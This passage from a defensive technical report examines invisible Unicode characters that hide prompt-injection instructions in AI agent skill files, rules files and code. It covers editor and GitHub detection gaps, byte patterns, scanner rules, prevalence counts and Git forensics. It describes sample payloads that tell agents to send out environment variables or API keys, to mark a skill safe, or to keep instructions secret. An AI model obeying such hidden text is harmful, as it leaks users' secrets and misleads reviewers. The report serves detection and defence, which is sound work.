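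The Unicode Consortium recommends that editors offer an option to show every default ignorable character, using small marks that don't change the character's normal effect. Windows Notepad, for example, uses a thin vertical bar for U+200C. The Consortium advises against highlighting individual look-alike letters, because people who write in other scripts would get so many false alarms that they would have to turn the feature off.

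Revealing hidden characters can damage legitimate text. The code editor Zed used to process invisible characters one at a time, which split emoji such as the pilot into their parts. Condrache fixed this in *Preserve compound emojis* by keeping each group of joined characters together.

### Variation selectors after GlassWorm

Endor Labs found that GlassWorm's variation selectors did not trigger the warnings that GitHub and many editors added after Trojan Source. Its report shows the malware's file in VS Code, where the payload looks empty, next to the same file in a hex editor, which displays the bytes.

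This is hard to reconcile with VS Code's list, which includes all 256 selectors. The Unicode Consortium's 2024 guidance also names VS Code as an editor that outlines them. The way the outline is drawn may explain the difference. The Consortium suggests drawing it around the visible character and everything attached to it. If 6,492 selectors follow a quotation mark, an editor that does this would draw one small box around them all, which a reviewer could easily overlook. In March 2026, a contributor named Peter pointed out on the Unicode mailing list that the guidance did not specifically cover runs of selectors.

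Other editors did not show the hidden characters. In January 2026, Iñiguez Goia reported in *vim does not display unicode variation selectors* that attackers were exploiting this in Vim, an editor popular with programmers. The project closed that report, and Rezende (2026) raised the problem again in March in *Add mitigations for attacks that use unicode steganography*. Rezende wanted Vim to warn users about such characters and to show each one as a code point in angle brackets, as it already does for a Mongolian character, U+180E.

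A contributor traced the cause to Vim's character tables. Vim treats the selectors from U+E0100 upward as marks that combine with the previous character and take up no room, so it discards them before drawing the text. Another contributor warned that selectors have legitimate uses. By early April the discussion had moved towards an optional setting, but nobody had posted a fix.

A change to the Unicode standard could lead all editors to make some hidden characters visible. In *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) proposed a formal category of "misplaced" invisible characters for Unicode 18.0. It would include any variation selector without a suitable character directly before it and any tag character outside a valid emoji. Software would have to draw a misplaced character as a missing glyph, typically an empty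 box.

Under this rule, 6,491 of GlassWorm's 6,492 selectors would appear as boxes, because only the one after the quotation mark has a visible character to modify. The proposal also treats an invisible character that repeats the one before it as almost always misplaced. The zero-width binary for "Hi" contains six such repeats, so six of its sixteen characters would become visible. A single U+200B after "npm" would stay hidden, since none of the proposed criteria covers it. The rule would also protect only people whose editors implement it.

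### GitHub's warnings and the view of a pull request

GitHub has warned about bidirectional text in files since October 2021, when it published *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text*. In May 2025, it added a warning that covers hidden Unicode text more generally. GitHub explained that software, particularly AI, may read such a file differently from how it looks. It advises users to open the file in an editor that displays the characters, such as VS Code, and check that they are necessary. This advice could fail for a SKILL.md file, because the reviewer might see no highlighting in VS Code due to the Markdown exception and conclude that the warning was a false alarm.

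GitHub's 2025 announcement mentions only file contents, not pull requests, where maintainers usually review changes. Earlier that year, Pillar Security had found that a pull request showed no sign of the characters. By May 2026 the warning had reached at least some pull requests, since Phoenix Security reported it on the .cursorrules files that TrapDoor's operators submitted. But the announcement doesn't list the code points that trigger the warning, so a reviewer can't assume that a file without one is clean.

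A diff, which compares the old and new versions of a file, can still give a clue when no warning appears. curl's *detecting malicious unicode* (2025) describes a test by James Fuller, a contributor to the download tool. He submitted a large cleanup of some scripts in which he had replaced one ASCII letter in a web address with an identical-looking letter from another alphabet. No reviewer remarked on the change, and none of the project's automatic checks caught it.

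When curl's lead developer reproduced the trick with an Armenian letter in place of a "g", GitHub's diff marked the line as changed but did not show why. Gitea, a rival code host, flagged the odd character. GitHub said later the same day that it was working on a fix. An invisible character can also make a diff show two identical-looking lines as a deletion and an addition. Such pairs are worth checking, though the cause is often harmless, such as a different kind of line ending.

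### Compilers and linters

Compiler checks tend to be narrower. The Rust compiler's list of controls that change text order still has the nine code points from the 2021 security advisory. All nine start with the byte E2 in UTF-8, so the compiler searches for each E2 and checks the three bytes starting there. This search misses tag characters, which start with F3, and variation selectors, which start with F3 or EF. The compiler also has a separate list called *INVISIBLE_CHARACTERS*, but in October 2026 it had only eight entries, too few to cover all the tag characters or variation selectors.

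Linters, which check files for likely mistakes, cover different characters. The Linux distribution Debian has a linter for its software packages. Debian's *unicode trojan* describes that linter's check for look-alike letters and twelve bidirectional controls, including U+200F, which Rust's list omits. Debian gives the check its "pedantic" severity and labels it experimental. The Pylint rule described earlier covers only the zero width space.

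Compilers and code linters wouldn't normally protect a skill's instructions, because they read programs rather than Markdown. They could find a bidirectional control in a skill's Python script but miss a hidden sentence in the SKILL.md beside it.

### Code points and raw bytes

Listing a file's code points is more reliable, because the output doesn't depend on the font or on which characters an editor flags as suspicious. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* demonstrates this with a file that appears in a browser as an empty pair of square brackets. A short script prints the number and official name of each character. Between the brackets it lists "TAG LATIN CAPITAL LETTER L", "TAG LATIN SMALL LETTER A" and so on, spelling "Language Log".

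A hex viewer gives the same information in a less readable form. These are the bytes to search for in a UTF-8 file:

| Characters | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|
| U+200B, U+200C, U+200D | E2 80 8B, E2 80 8C, E2 80 8D |
| U+2060 and U+FEFF | E2 81 A0 and EF BB BF |
| Tag characters | F3 A0 80 or F3 A0 81, then one more byte |
| Variation selectors U+FE00 to U+FE0F | EF B8 80 to EF B8 8F |
| Variation selectors U+E0100 to U+E01EF | F3 A0 84 to F3 A0 87, then one more byte |
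| Bidirectional controls | D8 9C; E2 80 8E and 8F; E2 80 AA to AE; E2 81 A6 to A9 |

In an English-language file, searching for the bytes F3 A0 is a good start because it finds every tag character and 240 of the 256 variation selectors. The search fails if the file isn't encoded in UTF-8, so the reviewer should check the encoding first. Cursor's agent, for example, sometimes wrote UTF-16. The search also misses characters written as escape codes or HTML entities.

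### Rehberger's scanner on two files

A script can apply such a search to a whole folder and rank the results. Rehberger published a simple scanner with his February 2026 test of hidden instructions in skills, and Embrace The Red describes its main rules:

1. The scanner decodes consecutive tag characters into ordinary text and includes the text in its report.
2. It raises the severity if more than ten tag characters appear in a row.
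3. It rates a file "high" if the total number of scattered characters exceeds 100.
4. It notes the presence of zero-width characters, variation selectors and many other code points, without decoding them.

Ten is a sensible limit for a run of tag characters, because the flag emoji for Scotland, England and Wales each contain only six. The limit of 100 is harder to assess because Rehberger doesn't specify whether the total includes only tag characters or every kind of invisible character, which matters for files with many emoji.

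Suppose a README contains 120 red hearts and a Scottish flag. The hearts use 120 variation selectors (one U+FE0F each), and the flag uses six tag characters. In a second file, a plain SKILL.md, somebody has hidden "Say hello first." in sixteen tag characters.

| | README with emoji | SKILL.md with a hidden sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run of tags | 6 | 16 |
| More than ten tags in a row? | No | Yes |
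| Total above 100? | No if only tags count (6); yes if selectors count too (126) | No (16) |
| Decoded text | "gbsct", the code for Scotland | "Say hello first." |

The scanner catches the hidden sentence whether its total includes selectors or only tags. If the total includes selectors, the scanner also rates the harmless README as high severity. Counting only tags would still leave some false alarms, since a page with twenty Scottish flags has 120 tags. The decoded text quickly settles both cases, so it is more useful than the severity alone.

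The scanner's rules are weaker for other encodings. The .cursorrules file in the June pull request to SurfSense contained a long message in zero-width characters, which the scanner would note but not decode. It would rate the file as high severity only if zero-width characters count towards the total, so a reviewer who reads only the severe results might miss it. When the scanner only notes such characters, the reviewer still has to apply the tests described earlier.

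Rehberger calls the tool "nothing fancy", and it produced many hits in a scan of his own research folder. Anyone who studies a scanner's rules can look for ways around them, so a scan with no hits does not prove that a file is clean.

### Checks in skill scanners and marketplaces

It is hard to tell which products look for invisible characters in skills. Rehberger wrote in February 2026 that he had seen skill scanners that lacked this check, but he didn't name them. He also had his agent propose the check to OpenClaw, an AI agent with a public skill marketplace, but OpenClaw may not have adopted it. Anthropic's Claude Code and claude.ai also differed from each other that month.

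Security staff choosing a scanner can now compare it against a standard description of invisible Unicode attacks. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information*, part of a widely used catalogue of attack methods, has an entry on the technique that covers zero-width spaces, variation selectors, bidirectional controls and hidden instructions for AI. A vendor may claim to cover the technique after testing only one of these families, so it is worth asking exactly which code points it tested.

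Testing a scanner directly is better than relying on the vendor's description. A team can make several copies of a harmless skill, each with "Say hello first." hidden in a different encoding, and add one copy that contains only emoji and Persian text. A good scanner should report the hidden sentences and not flag the last copy. The team should repeat the test after updates, given how quickly Claude Code's behaviour changed.

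### Stripping, blocking or flagging

Once a tool has found an invisible character, it can remove the character, reject the file or ask a person to decide. Removal, or stripping, protects the model most directly because the model never receives the hidden text, and it works even when nobody is available to review a warning. Small libraries make stripping easy, including the npm package *out-of-character*, which can detect or remove invisible characters across a folder. According to its documentation, some text is supposed to contain these characters, such as Khmer vowels.

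The damage depends on which characters the tool strips. Removing U+200C changes the Persian word for "a letter" to "names". The Sinhala name for Sri Lanka is misspelled without U+200D, and the burning heart emoji splits into a heart and a flame. Removing only tag characters is much safer, because no language needs them for spelling and the main loss is a few regional flags. Sourcegraph's filter for Amp does this, which makes it a reasonable default for a coding agent, though it doesn't remove messages hidden in zero-width characters or variation selectors.

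Stripping hidden characters also destroys evidence if the tool overwrites the original SKILL.md file, because an investigator can no longer decode the message or search other projects for the same sequence. The tool should give the model a cleaned copy and keep the original file unchanged, along with a record of what it removed and where.

Blocking a change leaves the file intact and forces someone to deal with the problem before merging. After Fuller's test, curl added an automatic check that validates every UTF-8 sequence in the repository. It fails on any non-ASCII character outside a small permitted set, except in specific exempt files. The developers first had to replace such characters in their test files with visible escape codes, and they found that some had got in by mistake.

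This policy suits curl because nearly all its files are plain ASCII. A skill collection full of emoji would fail the check constantly, and the maintainers might exempt so many files that the check became useless. A narrower rule could block only characters that have no legitimate purpose in the project, such as a long run of tag characters outside a flag emoji.

Flagging avoids both kinds of damage but relies on people to notice the warnings. Altfield published an automatic check for GitHub that extracts every non-ASCII character from the lines a pull request would add and prints the bytes with a warning. Because it ignores existing lines, it doesn't repeat warnings about emoji already in the project, but it also misses any hidden characters already there. It also flags accented letters and curly quotation marks, so reviewers may learn to ignore it.

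A project can use all three methods for different characters and files. It can block nearly all non-ASCII characters in a folder of English-language code, but documentation in Persian needs a check that accepts correctly placed joiners and flags the rest. An agent that downloads a skill from a stranger can strip tag characters from the copy it reads, while the original goes to a person who can investigate where the characters came from.

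## How often a hidden character is malicious

Rehberger's February 2026 scan of OpenClaw's and OpenAI's skill collections found invisible characters but no hidden instructions. His post on Embrace The Red gave no totals, so we can't tell from it what share of skills contain invisible characters. Figures from later, larger scans suggest that hidden payloads are very rare in public files and that most of the invisible characters a scanner flags are harmless.

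### Counts from skill collections

VirusTotal's October 2026 article on hidden instructions has the only large count of skills that separates invisible characters from other tricks. The company analysed 35,878 submitted skills and judged 6,637 of them malicious. It found that 90 of those hid the malicious instruction. Of these, 56 put it below a long stretch of blank lines, 28 put it in an HTML comment, and only six used invisible Unicode.

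Six skills are 0.09% of the malicious ones and 0.017% of the whole collection, or about 1 in 6,000. VirusTotal calls its counts lower bounds, because it counted a skill only if the instruction that its system had flagged was itself the hidden part. The six skills contain four distinct payloads:

| Apparent purpose of the skill | Invisible characters | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Making a million dollars | 182 tag characters on a line that looks empty | Tell the agent to send out the user's environment variables, but with a placeholder where the command should be |
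| Guidelines for testing software | 171 tag characters on a line that looks empty | Tell the agent to open the Calculator app, a common harmless demonstration |
| Checking an agent's memory files for hidden Unicode | 888 zero-width characters in the title, introduction and headings | Tell the agent to remember to end every reply with a line crediting the injection's author |
| Cleaning up text | 79 zero-width spaces next to ordinary spaces | Break up a visible instruction to send API keys to an outside server, so that keyword searches miss it |

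Only the text-cleaning skill looks like a real attempt at theft, and its invisible characters contain no message. The skill that checks memory files ends with a visible instruction for automated scanners to mark it as safe. A reviewer could easily dismiss this skill as test data, because such a tool might well contain examples of hidden Unicode.

Academic surveys of skills don't count invisible characters separately. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) collected 31,132 skills from two marketplaces and lists 31 with hidden instructions, but this category also includes instructions in code comments and Markdown formatting. We also can't calculate a rate from this figure, because the study's counts of individual problems are too small to cover the whole collection. They may come from a sample of 1,218 skills that deliberately included extra examples of rare problems. The study's tools included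 a scanner for invisible text, and a language model made the final decision on each flagged skill. Two researchers tested the method by labelling 200 skills themselves.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started with 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, requiring two researchers to agree on each. It found 16 instances of hidden instructions, a category that includes both comments and invisible Unicode. Even if all 16 used invisible characters and came from different skills, that would be about 1 in 6,100 skills. The true rate could be higher, because the researchers confirmed only behaviour that they observed in a test of up to 60 seconds. They may have missed hidden instructions that the agent ignored.

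At the security company Snyk, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, found prompt injection in 2.6% of the skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, but in none of the 100 most used skills on another marketplace, skills.sh. Their definition of prompt injection covers Unicode tricks, Base64, text in other languages and plain orders to ignore previous instructions. They suggest popularity may filter out bad skills, but caution that they didn't scan all of skills.sh. The sample is also too small to show much, since a random 100 skills would include no injections about 7% of the time even if 2.6% of all skills contained one.

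These studies also report much higher rates of security problems in general. *Agent Skills in the Wild* found vulnerabilities in 26.1% of skills, but these include careless practices such as not specifying which version of a library to install. Snyk found a critical problem in 13.4%. Neither figure is the chance that somebody tampered with a skill containing a zero-width space.

### Two million README files

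The best evidence on harmless characters comes from project documentation. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a scan of the README files of the two million most-starred repositories on GitHub. Nakibly and Babo found invisible Unicode in 1,777 files, or 0.09%, and decoded all 1,797 suspicious passages by hand.

Only one passage gave instructions to an agent reading the README. It used tag characters to tell language models to praise every commit by a named contributor, address the project's author by an honorific and keep the instructions secret. Nakibly and Babo didn't count this as an attack. They found attacks in four READMEs, but none of the attacks used invisible characters.

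Nearly all the other passages were legitimate. They included emoji, flags, Persian and Arabic spelling, and remnants of copied text. The rest included jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safety rules) and demonstrations of hidden text in security researchers' repositories. Copies of one well-known jailbreak had spread through lists of recommended projects, because the programs that generate these lists import repository descriptions automatically. The people who published the lists may not have known about the hidden text.

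The 0.09% covers only READMEs with suspicious patterns, such as tag characters, zero-width characters inside words or in runs, and clusters of the selectors from U+E0100 upward. The detector did not flag every invisible character, because even a red heart emoji contains one. It skipped code blocks because GitHub displays their contents, although invisible characters remain invisible there.

Nakibly and Babo also scanned 250,000 READMEs from repositories created during one week of October 2026, in case attackers preferred new and obscure projects. They reviewed 587 invisible-Unicode hits and found no injection.

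A README is an unlikely place for such an attack, because maintainers usually write it and would be attacking their own visitors. The study also examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, but searched those only for HTML comments. It did not cover instruction files or source code, where TrapDoor and GlassWorm put their hidden characters, so its results don't show how often invisible characters are malicious in a .cursorrules file or a JavaScript program.

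The study's manual review confirmed only 32 of the 1,019 items that a language model had labelled as attacks in issues, pull requests and comments. The model was classifying HTML comments, so its error rate might differ for invisible characters. Still, a count based on a model's labels is weaker evidence than one based on someone decoding the text.

### From a scanner hit to a probability

A scanner can catch nearly every payload, yet most of its alerts can still be false. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of 10,000 skills hold a hidden payload, and that two rules each catch 9 of the 10. One rule flags any invisible character, which 8% of the clean skills contain. The other flags only long runs of invisible characters that decode to text, which 0.02% of the clean skills contain.

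| | Any invisible character | Long decodable run |
|---|---|---|
| Skills with a payload that the rule flags | 9 | 9 |
| Clean skills that the rule flags | about 799 | about 2 |
| Predictive value | 9 of 808, about 1% | 9 of 11, about 82% |

The rules catch payloads equally well. Their predictive values differ because there are 999 clean skills for each one with a payload, so even a small error rate among clean skills produces many false alarms.

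The same calculation can be done with odds, which makes it easier to change one assumption at a time:

odds after the hit = odds before the hit × likelihood ratio

The prior odds, meaning the odds before the hit, are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is the share of payload skills that a rule flags divided by the share of clean skills it flags. For the broad rule, this is 0.9 ÷ 0.08, or 11.25. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of about 1 to 89, again a probability of about 1%. For the narrow rule, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.0002, or 4,500, and the odds become about 4.5 to 1, or 82%.

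The prior may matter as much as the rule. With the same likelihood ratios, the predictive value changes as follows:

| Share of skills with a payload | Any invisible character | Long decodable run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 82% |
| 1 in 6,000 | 0.19% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 4% |

The third row uses roughly the rate in VirusTotal's collection. If payloads are even rarer in ordinary skills, most hits from the narrow rule would also be false alarms.

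The 0.02% false alarm rate may also be too low. Nakibly and Babo's detector flagged 0.09% of popular READMEs and up to 0.23% of new ones. If the narrow rule flagged clean skills at those rates, the share of flagged skills that are malicious in the original example would fall from 82% to about 50% at the lower rate and 28% at the higher. But their detector didn't require the characters to decode, so a rule that does should raise fewer false alarms.

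The broad rule can still be useful as a first step. A script can decode the invisible characters in all 808 flagged skills, so a person needs to read only the results that form words and any cases where the characters are in suspicious positions.

### Language, file type, run length and decoding

The likelihood ratio depends heavily on language. Nearly every long Persian document contains U+200C because the spelling requires it. If almost all clean files and almost all malicious files contain the character, the ratio is close to 1, and the reviewer learns almost nothing from finding it. The ratio is much higher for an English file. A team with files in several languages should measure false alarms separately for each language.

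File type affects both the ratio and the prior. Emoji make variation selectors common in READMEs, whereas a project that keeps its source code in plain ASCII should have none. The likely payload also depends on file type. *SkillsBench* (2026) found that 59.9% of about 767,000 public skills contain only a SKILL.md file. These skills have no separate script to decode and run a hidden program, so a reviewer should look first for hidden instructions. In a JavaScript file, a decoder beside the characters would raise the odds of tampering far more than the characters alone.

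How a file arrived can also change the prior. An unexpected pull request from a stranger that adds a .cursorrules file fits a known attack method, so the reviewer might reasonably start from 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. Nobody has measured the rate for such pull requests, but the table shows how much the assumption matters.

Longer runs of hidden characters are generally more suspicious, and Graves recommends that filters target the patterns of particular encodings instead of whole categories of Unicode characters. But a rule based on length would probably miss the text-cleaning skill in VirusTotal's collection. In the passage VirusTotal quotes, the skill's zero-width spaces come in groups of two to four and don't decode to anything. To catch the skill, a scanner has to remove the spaces and search the remaining text.

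Even a long run of invisible characters that decodes to readable text may be harmless, as many of the decodable passages in the READMEs are. What the text says is further evidence of whether it is malicious. A jailbreak hidden in a list of recommended projects was probably copied there automatically, but there is no innocent explanation for a spreadsheet skill that contains a hidden instruction to upload passwords.

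A reviewer shouldn't multiply separate likelihood ratios for run length and decoding, because the two overlap. Once the reviewer knows that a run is long and consists of tag characters, successful decoding adds no evidence until someone reads the decoded text. Counting it as independent evidence would make the odds of tampering look far higher than they are.

### Skills submitted to a malware service

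VirusTotal judged 18.5% of the skills in its sample malicious, while *Do Not Mention This to the User* confirmed only 0.16% of a snapshot of public marketplaces as malicious. Different definitions explain some of the gap. VirusTotal's sample also probably underrepresents skills that worked as expected and raised no suspicion, because people often submit files that worry them, and researchers may submit their own demonstrations.

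This can make a rule look much better than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that people are 100 times as likely to submit a skill with a hidden payload as a clean one. The prior odds that a skill has a hidden payload would be 100 times higher among submitted skills than in ordinary use. The broad rule's predictive value would rise from about 1% to 53% without any change to the rule. A company that installed the rule after seeing the 53% figure would find that nearly all its alerts were false.

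Submitted samples also leave out malicious skills that nobody sends in. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a campaign called TrojanPony that copied popular skills and added Windows malware. On 26 November 2026, one of the malicious skills was still listed on skills.sh, where it had passed three security audits. Nobody had submitted its malicious files to VirusTotal. The campaign didn't depend on invisible characters, but a hidden instruction in a company's private CLAUDE.md could go uncounted for the same reason.

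A few prolific attackers can also dominate the totals. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that 86.3% of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub used the same trick, a fake requirement to install another program first. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, one publisher made 85 of the 157 malicious skills. If a publisher like that started using tag characters, VirusTotal's count of six could multiply within days. Counting distinct payloads as well as files would show whether many people had adopted the technique or one person had copied it many times.

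A team can avoid some of these problems by measuring false alarms in its own files, but it needs a large collection to test a narrow rule. If the rule flags none of 1,000 clean files, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, the rule's predictive value in the original example would be only 23%. To support the 0.02% figure, the team would need about 15,000 clean files with no false alarms. Copies of the same skill shouldn't count separately, since they would all pass or fail together.

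## Tracing a hidden character through version history

A scanner can show that a file currently contains an invisible character. To explain it, a reviewer needs to know when it was added and what else changed at the same time. The reviewer can often find both in Git, the program that records versions for every project on GitHub, because its search commands work on invisible characters as well as visible ones. But the most obvious command may return the wrong commit, and somebody with access to the project can rewrite the history.

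Suppose that on 10 July 2026 a scanner reports tag characters on line 5 of this invented SKILL.md, which is in a team's public repository:

```
1  ---
2  name: csv-report
3  description: Turns a CSV file into a short written report.
4  ---
5  - Read the whole file before you write anything.
6  - List the columns by name.
```

In the team's editor, line 5 seems to end at the full stop.

### Preserving the file

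The team should copy the file before anyone edits or deletes it. It should copy the file itself, because pasting the text into another program may remove the characters. The copy needs a name that no agent looks for. The team then calculates the copy's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one invisible character does:

```
cp skills/csv-report/SKILL.md ../case/original.txt
sha256sum ../case/original.txt
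git status --short
```

The team should record the hash, the date and the file's location separately from the copy. If someone later questions the evidence, a matching hash shows that the copy hasn't changed since the team made it. The last command shows whether the file on this computer differs from the last recorded version.

Next, the team closes any agent sessions in the project and moves the skill out of the folders where its agents look for skills. The team shouldn't ask a coding agent to investigate, because the agent would read the hidden text.

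The history needs a copy too:

```
git clone --mirror REPOSITORY case.git
```

A mirror contains every branch (a separate line of development) and every tag (a label on a particular version, unrelated to tag characters) that the server makes available. On GitHub, it also includes the commits behind pull requests. It has no ordinary project files, so an agent won't find a SKILL.md to load. Updating a mirror makes its branches match the server's current ones, so the team should keep this copy unchanged and work in a second one.

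Team members who already have a clone should copy the whole folder, including the hidden .git folder, before they download any updates. An old clone may contain commits that the server no longer offers.

### Listing and decoding the run

A short Python script lists every character outside the basic English set, with its line number:

```
text = open("../case/original.txt", encoding="utf-8").read()
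for number, line in enumerate(text.split("\n"), 1):
    for char in line:
        if ord(char) > 126:
            print(number, f"U+{ord(char):04X}")
```

For this file, it prints sixteen results, all on line 5, starting with U+E0053, U+E0061 and U+E0079. Subtracting E0000 from each code point gives the ASCII codes for "Say hello first."

That sentence is harmless, but the team couldn't know this beforehand. The team should run the script in a terminal that no agent is reading, and save the decoded text to a file without executing it. It should keep only results between hexadecimal 20 and 7E, the printable ASCII characters, because control characters can change how a terminal behaves. If a suspicious file comes with its own decoder, the team should write a separate script instead of running the attacker's code.

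### What blame, -S and -G find

The file has four commits in its history:

| Commit | Author and date | Message | Effect on line 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1f09c2 | Ana, 3 March | Add CSV report skill | Creates the line, with no invisible characters |
| 5be7d14 | Ben, 12 May | Fix typo in csv-report | Adds the sixteen tag characters |
| c83e6f0 | Chloe, 2 June | Format Markdown files | Changes the bullet from an asterisk to a hyphen |
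| 9d20ab7 | Ana, 20 June | Move skills into one folder | None; the file moves from csv-report to skills/csv-report |

The team doesn't have the last column yet. It can work it out with three searches:

```
git blame -L 5,5 HEAD -- skills/csv-report/SKILL.md

git log --all --oneline -S$'\xF3\xA0\x81\x93\xF3\xA0\x81\xA1\xF3\xA0\x81\xB9'

git log --all --oneline -G$'\xF3\xA0\x81\x93\xF3\xA0\x81\xA1\xF3\xA0\x81\xB9'
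```

The twelve bytes in the second and third commands are the word "Say" in tag characters. Writing them as codes, which works in the bash and zsh shells, avoids pasting invisible characters.

| Search | Commits it lists |
|---|---|
| blame | c83e6f0 (Chloe) |
| log -S | 5be7d14 (Ben) |
| log -G | c83e6f0 (Chloe) and 5be7d14 (Ben) |

According to Git's documentation, `git blame` shows which commit last modified each line. Chloe's formatting tool replaced the asterisk at the start of line 5, so `git blame` shows her commit for that line, although the run of hidden characters was already there. A team that checked only `git blame` would wrongly suspect Chloe.

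The -S search counts how often a string occurs before and after each commit, and lists the commits where the count changed. It lists Ben's commit, which raises the run's count from zero to one, but omits Chloe's, which leaves the count at one.

The -G search looks for a match in any line that a commit adds or removes. Git treats an edited line as a deletion followed by an addition, and both versions of Chloe's line contain the run, so -G reports the commit even though the change was elsewhere on the line. Junio C Hamano, Git's maintainer, pointed out this difference when he added -G.

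Running blame with --ignore-rev c83e6f0 makes Git assign blame as though the formatting commit had never happened, which should lead to Ben's commit here. Blame's -w option wouldn't help because it only ignores changes in spacing, and an asterisk isn't a space. -S is the easier place to start, since --ignore-rev requires the team to know which commit to ignore.

The -S search can also miss changes. Suppose the team wants to find every change to hidden text and searches for F3 A0, the two bytes at the start of every tag character. If somebody replaced "Say hello first." with another sixteen-character sentence, the number of matches would stay at sixteen, so -S would miss the replacement. A search for the word "Say" or a search with -G would find it.

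The documentation also warns that -S doesn't detect text that moves within a file. If a commit moves a lone U+200B from a heading into a command, the count stays the same, so the reviewer needs -G to find that commit.

Blame also covers only lines still in the file. If a maintainer has already deleted the hidden run, the reviewer can still find it with -S, which lists the commit that added it and the one that removed it.

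### Renames, branches and merges

The -S command above deliberately omits a file path. If the team had limited the search to skills/csv-report/SKILL.md, Git would have ignored the old location. Ana's June commit would have looked like the creation of a new file containing the hidden run, and -S would have listed it. Without a path, Git detects the move, finds the count unchanged and leaves the commit out.

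Git recognises a move by comparing contents, and by default the two versions must be at least 50% similar. If somebody moves a short skill and rewrites most of it in the same commit, -S may list the move as well. To see a file's earlier names, a reviewer can run:

```
git log --follow --oneline -- skills/csv-report/SKILL.md
```

If the project is so large that the search has to be limited to the file's path, the reviewer should include every old name of the file and add `--full-history`. When given a path, Git by default simplifies the history to what explains the file's final state, which can hide a side branch where the characters appeared temporarily.

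The `--all` option extends the search to every branch and tag in the copy. Without it, Git searches only the history that leads to the current commit. Even `--all` can't find commits that the copy never received. Automated build systems often download only the latest few commits, and in such a shallow clone the oldest commit appears to add every file it contains. The team can check for a shallow clone with `git rev-parse --is-shallow-repository`.

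Squashing combines all the commits on a branch into one before they join the main branch. A search of the main branch then finds only the combined commit, which might contain forty changes besides the hidden run. GitHub keeps the original commits with the pull request, so the mirror should have them. For pull request 214, a reviewer with an ordinary clone can download them with "git fetch origin pull/214/head".

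Merges need a separate search because the default -S search skips changes made in them. A merge is a commit that joins two branches, and it can contain changes that neither branch had. If two people edited line 5 differently, and the person who combined their work added the hidden run while resolving the conflict, the default search would miss it. The manual has mentioned that merges are skipped since King's *doc/git-log*, a change to the documentation. King explains that comparing a merge with all its parents takes a lot of computation, which is why "git log" doesn't do it by default, although "git show" does.

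Adding -c makes the search include merges:

```
git log --all --oneline -c -S$'\xF3\xA0\x81\x93\xF3\xA0\x81\xA1\xF3\xA0\x81\xB9'
```

This command compares each merge with its parents and lists only files that differ from every parent. An ordinary merge that brings in Ben's commit doesn't appear, because its version of the file matches the one on Ben's branch. To find when the run reached the main branch, the reviewer can replace "--all" and "-c" with "--first-parent main". Git then compares each merge with the previous state of that branch.

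### Comparing the versions before and after

The search has led to Ben's commit, 5be7d14. The team extracts the file as it was just before that commit and just after it:

```
git show 5be7d14^:csv-report/SKILL.md > before.txt
git show 5be7d14:csv-report/SKILL.md > after.txt
wc -c before.txt after.txt
git show --stat --format=fuller 5be7d14
```

Older versions of PowerShell on Windows save this kind of output as UTF-16, so the team should use another shell.

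The first file is 160 bytes long and the second is 225. The commit message mentions only a typo, and the visible change is one letter, from "colums" to "columns". That letter accounts for one of the 65 added bytes, and the sixteen tag characters take up the other 64.

To find the addition within line 5, the team can run `git diff` with the option `--word-diff-regex=.` (including the final dot), which compares the lines character by character and marks where the addition begins and ends. On many screens the markers will seem to have nothing between them, so the team may also want to run the code-point script on both files.

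The last command lists the other files in the commit and shows the commit's author and committer dates. The team should check whether the commit also changed other skills, scripts or instruction files, since those changes may explain the hidden character.

### What the first appearance can mean

On this evidence, a focused edit added the run of invisible characters. Small commits are the easiest to interpret because they leave few other explanations. Correcting a typo doesn't explain a hidden sentence, though it might explain a single U+200B if Ben had pasted the corrected word.

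If the -S search had returned Ana's first commit instead, the characters would have come in with the original file. People mostly share skills by copying them, so Ana might have imported this one without knowing it contained hidden characters. The repository has no record of the file before the import, so the team would have to find the source and repeat the search there.

If the commit is a merge and one parent already contains the run of invisible characters, the merge only carried it over, and the search continues on that parent's branch. If neither parent contains it, the person or tool that resolved the conflict introduced it.

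Sometimes the run is in the published package but not in the repository. In an update to its report on the ForceMemo attacks, The Hacker News describes malicious versions of two packages for React Native, a toolkit for mobile apps. Attackers published both versions directly to npm in March 2026, with no matching releases on GitHub. Someone who examined only the repositories would have missed the change.

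Those versions contained a script that ran during installation, so a reviewer should download such a package without installing it. For npm, the command is "npm pack" followed by the package's name and version. The reviewer can then unpack the archive and compare each file with the corresponding version in the repository. Generated code will often differ for innocent reasons, but a SKILL.md should normally be identical. A difference there would point to the build process, the publishing account or the registry.

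An empty search result doesn't prove that the repository never held the text. The source might contain a visible escape code that the build process turns into a real character, or somebody might have removed the relevant commit from the history.

The run may also exist only on one person's computer. If malware planted the instruction file there, as TrapDoor's did, the file has no history until somebody commits it. This is why the team ran "git status" at the start.

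### Names and dates in a commit

Ben's name on the commit doesn't prove that Ben made it. Each commit has an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who recorded it in its current form. They can be different people, as in an example from Graphite's *Git commit date* where Bob commits changes that Alice wrote.

Whoever makes the commit controls all of this information. The `--author` and `--date` options of `git commit` replace the author's name and date. Git's *Date Formats* lists a setting for each of the two dates, so anyone can backdate the committer date too. The committer's name and email come from that person's own configuration. Without a valid cryptographic signature, these entries are unverified.

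Most people see only one of the dates, because Git's standard log shows the author date and leaves out the committer date. This command prints both, with the author date first:

```
git log --format='%h %as %cs %s'
```

### ForceMemo and the altered commits

In March 2026, attackers exploited this on a large scale. *ForceMemo* (Sharma, 2026) describes how they used stolen GitHub accounts to add malware to hundreds of Python repositories. StepSecurity, the company that discovered the campaign, traced the thefts to GlassWorm's editor extensions.

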